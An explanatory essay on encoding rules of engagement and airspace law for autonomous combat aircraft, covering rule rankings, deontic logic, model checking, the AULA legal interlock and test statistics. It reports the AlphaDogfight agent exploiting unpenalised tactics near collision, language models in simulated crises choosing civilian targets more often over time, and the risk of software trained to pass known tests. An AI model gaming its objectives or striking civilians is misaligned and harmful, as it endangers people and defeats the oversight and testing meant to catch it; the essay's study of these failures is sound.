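Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a tolerance. The software estimates how badly a route might break the rule, allowing for how others may react to the route. The estimate can be the average result, the worst one, or the average of the worst few per cent. The software then subtracts the tolerance and treats anything below zero as zero. Routes within the tolerance tie on that rule, so lower-ranked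 rules can separate them.

The tolerance can also change which route is chosen. If an engineer set a tolerance of 3 kilometres for the border buffer, route B would break no rule and would beat route C. This has the same effect as redrawing the buffer, so only the authority that set the buffer should choose the tolerance.

### When a low-ranked rule prevents a collision

The formation procedure comes last in the table, but such procedures exist partly to keep aircraft apart. If route C would take the jet through cloud and across the path of the crewed fighter, choosing C because of the ranking could kill the fighter's pilot. The error comes from ranking rules by the document they appear in, when one document can contain both rules that protect lives and rules that only keep things orderly.

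Engineers can fix this by scoring the risk to people separately and ranking it first. If route C carries a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the crewed fighter, and A and B endanger nobody, the software rejects C at the first comparison. It then chooses A, because A breaks only the airspace order, although a shell might destroy the uncrewed jet.

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea already work similarly. They put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the rules for particular encounters, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*.

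The same arrangement would be dangerous for weapons. If the safety of friendly crews ranked above the law of armed conflict, the software could accept unlawful harm to civilians to slightly reduce the risk to a pilot. The score should count everyone in danger, and the legal bans on attacks should stay outside the ranking as vetoes. The aircraft can then compare routes with unlawful attacks excluded from its options.

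### Self-defence and other exceptions

A ranking also handles self-defence badly. Under the American rules, a ban on firing near a border does not apply to unit self-defence. If engineers put self-defence at the top of a ranking, it would apply all the time, and the software might attack early to reduce a danger that had barely begun. The log would also wrongly record self-defence near the border as a breach of the ban.

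Deontic logics, which represent actions as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, are better suited to this. In the standard version, a duty to do something and a duty not to do it contradict each other, and a computer can draw no useful conclusion from a contradiction. Engineers therefore add exceptions, so that a rule holds unless a stronger rule applies to the same facts and supports the opposite conclusion.

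A short set of rules for the border might be:

- **Border ban:** within ten miles of the border, firing is forbidden.
- **Self-defence:** if an aircraft attacks the formation, firing to stop the attack is permitted. This defeats the border ban.
- **End of the attack:** if the attacker has turned away and no longer threatens anyone, the self-defence permission lapses.
- **Protected aircraft:** firing on a medical aircraft that has kept its protection is forbidden. The self-defence permission does not defeat this.

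The self-defence permission overrides the border ban when an enemy fighter attacks. Once the fighter turns for home, the permission lapses and the ban applies again without anyone changing a setting. Investigators can later see which rule applied at each moment.

Arkin told Robohub that much of his group's work rested on first-order predicate logic, a standard way of writing statements about objects and their properties. He said the logic did not have to be deep because so much was explicit. A line ten miles from a border is explicit, but somebody still has to define when an aircraft "attacks" or "no longer threatens anyone".

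### When nobody has ranked two rules

The border buffer has so far outranked the artillery zone because the buffer came from the ROE. If the air commander had instead added the buffer to the day's orders, and a land commander of equal standing had set the artillery zone, the maxims for choosing between orders would not help, because neither commander could overrule the other.

Rulebooks allow for this because they need only a partial order, in which some pairs of rules have no ranking. Censi and colleagues define one route as at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on a higher-ranked one. Route C still beats both A and B, because the buffer and the artillery zone each rank above the formation procedure. But A does worse than B on the artillery zone, B does worse than A on the buffer, and neither makes up for this on a higher-ranked rule, so A and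 B are unranked.

This has no effect while C is available. If C would endanger the crewed fighter, the software has two routes left and no authorised way to choose between them.

Engineers can legitimately add the two rules' scores together only if someone with authority over both rules has approved how much each counts against the other. Adding the scores treats the rules as equal, and Wongpiromsarn distinguishes rules of equal rank from rules that cannot be compared. Adding them with the original weights would favor B, by 20 points to 40.

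When two rules are not ranked against each other, developers at a car company are free to choose, and Censi and colleagues describe them filling the gaps until every rule has a place. A military aircraft should instead refer the conflict to a person. The mathematics doesn't do this automatically, so engineers have to stop the planner from taking whichever route it found first. The jet would send the joint force commander's duty officer both routes, their measured breaches and the time left, and circle short of the storm while it waited. If no answer came, it would follow the same kind of published default as for a lost link.

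The answer can also become a permanent rule. If the duty officer ranks the buffer above the artillery zone, the software will choose A in future. With the opposite ranking, it will choose B. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a missing priority never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains, so under either ranking the software will still prefer C to both whenever C is safe. This guarantee does not hold for weights, and Lercher and colleagues point out that changing even one weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to audit.

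#### Ships with two duties

Lercher and colleagues applied partial orders to ships in October 2026. A ship being overtaken must hold its course and speed. If a third vessel is crossing from its right, the ship must also give way by turning to starboard. The rules cover pairs of vessels and do not specify which duty to break when a ship has both.

In their method, regulators rank general concerns such as avoiding collisions, and software works out each ship's priorities in each encounter. Across seven encounters with up to four vessels, the researchers could show, for every breach, either that the ranking had required it or that no available manoeuvre would have avoided it. Such an explanation would be more useful to an accident inquiry than a weighted total. The method also identified ships that departed from the agreed solution. It would probably work better among friendly jets than against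 an enemy, who has no reason to agree on a solution.

#### How many priorities to settle

If rules are left unranked, there can be too many possible conflicts to refer each one for a decision. In 2019, Censi and colleagues were using about 15 rules in their self-driving cars and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, which would make 19,900 pairs. They planned to sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, and twelve groups would make 66 pairs. A planning staff could settle the priority within each of those 66 pairs before an operation, then look inside each group for unranked pairs of rules that are likely to matter on a particular mission.

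### Finding conflicts before take-off

A ranking helps the aircraft choose during a flight, but planners can also look for conflicts beforehand by using model checking. An engineer writes a rule in formal logic and builds a simplified model of the aircraft and its surroundings. A program then explores every sequence of events the model allows, and either confirms that the rule always holds or produces a sequence that breaks it.

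*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of this method, in which Webster and colleagues checked the control system of an uncrewed aircraft against three of the Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. Under these rules, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make any turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission.

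They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The rule for the artillery zone would be "always, if the zone is active, the jet is outside it". Linear temporal logic describes a single course of events, so it cannot express the rule that the jet must always be able to reach its holding area. That rule needs a logic that covers the different ways events could unfold.

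In the storm example, the checker could find a moment when the storm is ahead, the artillery zone and the buffer lie on either side, and the crewed fighter blocks the way out of formation. Planners could then move the zone or set the missing priority the day before. But the checker will find that moment only if the engineer included storms in the model.

Sogokon and colleagues stress this dependence on the model and add that the formal rule must mean the same as the original wording. They do not think it feasible to formalise all of the Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. An aircraft that passes checks on three rules may still break the others.

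### What resists encoding

Many rules use words such as "reasonable" rather than quantities that engineers can measure, such as seconds and kilometres. Sogokon and colleagues give examples from driving. A German rule forbids drivers moving left to overtake from endangering anyone behind them. Before researchers could formalise it, they had to define "endangered" in measurable terms. The company Mobileye wrote its own precise definition of "reasonable care". Critics said it focused on ensuring that the car was not to blame for an accident rather than on avoiding the accident. Researchers cannot yet formalise rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

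The duty to take feasible precautions raises the same difficulty, as the dispute over NATO's flying altitudes in 1999 showed.

#### Proportionality

Arkin's governor searches for the weapon and firing position that cause the least harm, but even the least harmful attack may be disproportionate. The governor therefore rejects attacks whose harm is too high for the target's military necessity. This requires a person to decide in advance how much harm each target would justify, and that figure may be out of date by the time the aircraft arrives.

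#### Hostile intent

In *Cutting the Cord*, Trsek (2014), a US Air Force officer and former F-15 pilot, argues for expressing hostile intent in numbers. Trsek accepts that a machine cannot feel threatened, but thinks measurable criteria are readily achievable in air combat. Pilots already fire at targets 20 or 30 miles away that they cannot see, relying on electronic evidence such as the target's starting point, speed, height and lack of a friendly code. Under Trsek's proposal, commanders would set the confidence required for each type of target, and the aircraft would not fire below it. Whoever accepted a lower threshold would be responsible for the added risk.

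He is right about how little a pilot can see at that distance, and a written threshold would show how much error a commander had accepted. But most of his criteria help identify an aircraft and are less useful for judging what its crew intends. A lost airliner and a bomber may both descend towards a base without answering the radio. The criteria would therefore work better under a status-based rule than under one that requires hostile intent. An enemy that learned the thresholds could also stay just inside them until it was ready to attack.

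#### Doubt

The governor assigns a degree of certainty to each identification and compares it with a threshold set before the mission. Its designers assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell targets apart and report their uncertainty accurately.

A percentage may not show why an identification is doubtful. Suppose two sensors each give a 90 per cent chance that a contact is hostile. If the software starts from even odds and treats the two results as independent, it will calculate a chance of nearly 99 per cent. But if both results depend on the same faulty identification equipment, the second adds no information, and the contact may be a friendly jet. The watch team on USS Gettysburg did not know its equipment was faulty, and software would need some way to detect such a fault.

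Engineers can limit the damage by letting software use such numbers to stop an attack or prompt a question, but never as the only basis for approving an attack on a crewed aircraft.

### Orders that run as code

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes turning the orders themselves into software. The proposal, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), covers AI systems in business and government as well as defence.

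For a military mission, a planner would write an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with clauses a computer can apply. Each clause states a condition, the act the clause permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The officer who approves the plan also puts the clauses into force, and the system records that officer as having set the limits. ROE and targeting directives would go through the same process.

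A component called a legal interlock tests each act before the aircraft carries it out, and can allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named commander. Onboard hardware can keep applying the clauses when the link fails, and the aircraft's authority lapses at set limits of area, time and type of target. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains carries four clauses. Two more run on the network and check the drone's records once the link returns.

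The interlock does much the same job as Arkin's governor, but AULA adds a record of who approved each rule and which version applied. Accident investigators would need that record.

Testing each act alone would not be enough to solve the storm example. If one clause closes the artillery zone, another closes the buffer and a third keeps the jet in formation, the test would deny all three routes. The drafter would have to add a ranking or leave the choice to a person. Blycha and colleagues accept that the weight given to each instrument affects the outcome when several interact, and that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents.

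Escalation has limits too. AULA records who approved a request, but Blycha and colleagues say it does not stop someone from approving without thinking, and that they have not worked out how to present requests at the speed and volume the system would generate. A pilot supervising several jets would be as overloaded as before, although AULA would keep a better record of the mistakes.

A clause could require separate approval from both a commander and a legal officer for certain kinds of attack. This would change who decides, because the lawyer, who now only advises, would have a veto. Governments that want this change should therefore adopt it openly as policy.

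AULA would also let allies load their national caveats into a shared agreement that each side's system applies. But the system compares versions of the agreement only after an act, unless the allies have required joint approval for that type of act. If two allied jets carried different versions, the system might record the difference only after one had fired on the other.

Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. A weapon that uses AULA would still need a legal review. They plan to cover lethal autonomous weapons in a later paper. They describe their statements that AULA prevents certain failures as design claims, which still need a formal specification and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat the system. Simulations are under way, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet published the results.

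They have also not yet reported how long each check takes. A half-second delay would not matter when choosing a route round a storm, but it could when another aircraft is 200 metres away, because a jet at 480 knots covers about 120 metres in that time. Collision avoidance should therefore not have to wait for the interlock.

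## Testing whether an autonomous aircraft keeps the rules

Writing rules into software does not ensure that an aircraft will keep them. The code may misstate an order, the sensors may misread the situation, or the software may behave differently in the air than it did on a computer. These faults need different checks, and a sensible order of work is:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
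|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the weapon | Whether forces could use it lawfully, and under what limits | That a particular attack will be lawful |
| Review of the encoded rules by lawyers and aircrew | Whether the code means the same as the orders | Whether the jet will recognise the situations the rules describe |
| Simulation | How the software acts in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to fly | Whether real sensors, weather and opponents match the simulated ones |
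| Flight test | Whether the simulator's results hold in the air | Much about rare situations, because flights are few |
| Exercise | Whether the jets work with real orders, radio links and people | How they behave against an enemy who is trying to deceive them |
| Monitoring in service | What happens in real operations | Faults before they occur, or errors that the jet's own log also contains |
| Fresh review after a software change | Which earlier results still apply | That the change did nothing outside the cases tested again |

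### Reviewing the weapon and its rules

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a State that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it also reviews its weapons. Reviewers can judge a conventional bomb largely from its accuracy and its effects. The lawfulness of an autonomous jet also depends on how often its software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, which nobody knows at the design stage. Lawyers therefore need to review the jet both before and after testing. Before testing, they can reject a hopeless design and list what the tests must measure. Afterward, they can use the results to set conditions, such as allowing attacks only over open sea.

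Lawyers and aircrew should then read the encoded rules together, because they notice different mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules for air combat, requires two aircraft meeting head-on to pass to the right, unless that would make their paths cross. An engineer might encode the rule but omit the exception, and a pilot would probably notice the omission. The manual also requires crews who are unsure which limits on manoeuvring apply to use the more restrictive ones, and the software needs the same default.

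Reviewers can give lawyers and pilots the same fifty written situations and ask each separately what the jet should do. If they disagree, the order is ambiguous, and its author should clarify it before anyone changes the code.

In civil aviation, Project Bluebird is similarly assessing the AI air traffic controllers it develops by the standards that British instructors apply to human trainees. Under the plan in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), instructors will judge an AI controller's safety, planning, coordination and clarity. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports trial assessments of two prototypes, one of which follows rules drawn from training materials and expert interviews.

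Instructors can spot a solution that no competent controller would choose, even if it breaks no rule. But an exam for human controllers relies on the assumption that someone who handles ten exercises well will handle the eleventh sensibly. That assumption is weaker for software, which may do well on ten exercises and fail badly on one that looks much the same to a person.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

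The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, held a contest in 2019 and 2020, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams entered. An agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat the other seven and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020).

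The agent turned hard towards its opponent from the start and fired from nearly head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid. Within 9,000 feet, pilots must break off any gun attack at more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. They must also stay at least 500 feet apart. The Center for Public Integrity says the agent's tactics brought it within 100 feet of a collision.

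The agent had not disobeyed anything, because the simulation did not include these limits. Aviation Week's article *DARPA* quotes the programme's manager as saying that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The human pilot said that habits from training made him reluctant to take such shots, and that the AI exploited this. The contest shows that software trained to win will use any tactic that its training does not penalise. It is not evidence that AI pilots break the law, because the limits exist to prevent accidents in training and would not apply in real combat.

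The simulation did include a minimum altitude. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had hit it in almost half of their defensive situations, and the company then worked to eliminate this. In the last fight, the human pilot flew down to the minimum to tempt the agent below it, but the agent stayed above.

The contest tested little else about rules. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, so it never had to identify anything. Its "gun" was a cone that did damage whenever it touched the target, so the agent did not have to decide whether to fire.

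### The X-62A flights

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. This time the developers included the training rules and safety protocols. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, built them into the software that connects the agents to the aircraft, and looked for problems with them before flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team also had to add limits on structural load, which the simulations had lacked.

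| Measure | Official figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) |
| Lines of flight-critical software changed | More than 100,000 | Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* |
| Closest approach to a crewed F-16 | 2,000 feet | Kohler |
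| Times a safety pilot switched off the AI during the dogfights | 0 | Kohler |
| Violations of the training rules | 0 | Commandant of the Test Pilot School, in The Debrief |

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts the 21 flights as coming before the dogfights of September 2023, so the total may be higher.

These results are a clear improvement on 2020, most likely because the developers made the rules part of training and testing. But the closest approach was four times the 500-foot minimum, so the flights did not show what the agents would do near that limit. Officials have classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell whether obeying the rules made the AI lose any fights. The Pentagon also said the team had worked "in advance of formal verification methods", which means the team tested whether the agents complied but did not prove that they always would.

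*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software on the X-62A that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a safety limit. In September 2024, human pilots deliberately tried to force the aircraft past its limits, and the software passed all 14 test points. This did not test an AI pilot, but software that can stop a person trying to exceed the limits should also help against a faulty AI pilot.

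### Beyond visual range, and Emerald Flag

In a practice dogfight everyone knows who the opponent is, but at longer distances a pilot has to work that out from sensors. The rules on identification then matter more than those on spacing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A had not used real sensors or faced jamming or uncooperative opponents.

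The Air Force has since filled part of this gap. In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights using an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits that users had set (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). DARPA has also begun flying AI agents on ordinary F-16s converted for the purpose, with a pilot who can take over by flipping a switch. It plans to use these aircraft to test teams in combat beyond visual range. The programme's manager said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it (DARPA, 2026).

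The Air Force's CCA are at a similar point. In November they flew in formation and practised tactics for combat beyond visual range for the first time (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). Both designs have also fired a live missile, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the targets were digital. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not that the jet can tell a real bomber from a real airliner.

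By 3 December 2026, two jets of each design had left Nevada for Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for the Air Force's CCA. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that they will join crewed fighters in a practice offensive. An officer from the unit preparing the CCA for service said it would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain of steps in an attack. He hoped to learn whether the radio works, whether the button for designating a target works, and whether pilots come to trust the CCA.

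Those aims are reasonable for a first exercise, but they mostly concern equipment and confidence. To test whether the uncrewed jets keep the rules, the organisers could change an airspace closure during the flight, cut a communications link, or send in a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. They could also call "knock it off", the standard radio call that makes every aircraft in a training fight stop manoeuvring, and time how long the uncrewed jets take to respond.

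An exercise can also reveal rules that no longer fit. The U.S. Air Force manual of 2022 requires crewed aircraft to stay at least 1,000 feet from remotely piloted ones, even when they are in radio and visual contact. If that rule covers CCA, a pilot would need an exception to fly in closer formation with them.

DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force will not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes before the exercise and will release only limited details afterwards. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a known weakness. But if the Air Force later calls the exercise a success, outsiders will not know what would have counted as failure. The Air Force could share the criteria and results with cleared evaluators from outside the programme without publishing them.

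### Language models that choose targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested a different kind of AI, the large language model. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, and chose military actions and targets over several turns. Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. He also gave each strike a simulated civilian casualty value and recorded the average and maximum.

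All three models selected civilian objects as targets, which breaches the principle of distinction. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These figures cannot be used to estimate how often a CCA would break the rules. The models were general-purpose products, now well behind the best available, and they chose actions from written descriptions without reading sensors or controlling an aircraft. The agents on the X-62A, by contrast, learned to fly by training in simulated combat, and separate software enforced limits on what they did. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. His results are more relevant to software that proposes targets or plans to a headquarters.

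The rise over time is still relevant to testing aircraft. Tests of single decisions would miss behaviour that gets worse as a mission goes on, so some trials should last as long as a real patrol.

### What a clean record proves

If a jet breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and it is lower for any higher rate. So if testers see no violations in 300 trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For any large number of trials without a violation, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

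| Trials without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 (the test points for the X-62A's safety limits) | 19% |
| 21 (the X-62A's reported flights, if each counts as one trial) | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but the trials alone cannot show that. A limit of 1 per cent is not reassuring for a large fleet. If 500 jets each met the relevant situation once a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean five violations a day, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean one every two days.

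Testers who see one violation need about 473 trials in total, instead of 300, to show that the violation rate is below 1 per cent. If the engineers correct the fault, they have new software, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

#### Why trials are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but they usually have a lot in common. Suppose that none of the X-62A's 27 infrared intercepts had broken a rule. Counting each intercept as a trial would give an upper limit of 10.5 per cent on the failure rate. But intercepts on the same flight have the same weather, sensor settings and software version. If those decide the outcome, each of the eight flights counts as one trial, and the limit is 31 per cent. The right figure is somewhere in between.

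Simulations can mislead more badly because they are so easy to repeat. A developer might run 30 scenarios 100 times each, with small changes to the starting positions, and report 3,000 clean trials. If the software always responds the same way to a given scenario, the developer has learned no more than 30 trials would show, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Any error in the simulator also affects every run. If friendly transponders always work in the simulator, a million runs will not show what the jet does when one fails.

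### Looking for rare conflicts

In the storm example, every route round the weather broke some rule. Suppose such a storm occurs on one flight in 10,000. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen flights would have a 74 per cent chance of not including one. Testers could then report a violation rate below 0.1 per cent without knowing what the jet does in such a storm.

Testers can instead start 300 simulations with the storm already blocking the route, varying its size, the wind, the jet's fuel and the position of the crewed fighter. If the jet chooses correctly every time, its error rate in that conflict is probably below 1 per cent. If the conflict arises in one flight in 10,000, that means less than one such error per million flights. Showing this with random flights would take about three million flights.

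The one-in-a-million figure depends on the estimate that such storms are rare, which weather records can support. But when an enemy can cause a conflict between rules on purpose, testers should rely on the aircraft's error rate in that conflict and ignore how rarely the conflict arises by chance.

Testers can look for such conflicts in the sequences of events that a model checker finds, or work through every pair of rule groups. Running 300 simulations for each of the 66 pairs in the earlier estimate would make 19,800. Testers can also reconstruct past accidents, such as a friendly jet with a failed transponder descending towards a missile battery, or helicopters using the code for a different area. Pilots who try to make the autonomous aircraft break a rule, as they did with the X-62A's safety limits, may find conflicts that nobody thought to list.

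Before each trial, someone has to write down what the jet should do. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the jet should ask a person, and it fails the test if it picks a route without asking, even a sensible one. Testers should also record how close the jet came to each limit. If the limit is 500 feet from another aircraft, a jet that stays 510 feet away in every trial keeps the rule but has much less room for error than one that stays 2,000 feet away.

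### In service, and after every change

Once the jets are in service, their logs should record close calls and requests to people as well as violations, because a growing number of close calls can warn commanders before anything goes wrong. But if a jet mistakes a relief flight for a bomber, its log will record a bomber, so investigators should compare a sample of logs with an independent record, such as the tracks from a radar aircraft. Commanders should decide before a campaign what would make them ground the fleet, since they may be reluctant to ground it during one.

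Every software change reduces the value of earlier test results. The X-62A's engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same software. They updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety trip system with letting teams revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

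That pace made sense for research flights with pilots aboard and a separate system protecting the aircraft. It would be much riskier for armed jets with nobody in the cockpit. A system that stops dangerous dives cannot detect when new software starts mistaking airliners for bombers.

How much testing to repeat depends on what has changed. After a map update, engineers can rerun the airspace tests automatically in an afternoon. If the order of priority between rules changes, the lawyers and whoever approved the rules of engagement should review it again. A retrained neural network needs the full set of simulations and some new flights, because nobody can tell by inspecting it which of its responses have changed. Evaluators should also keep some test cases secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the software to pass those cases without improving its performance on others.
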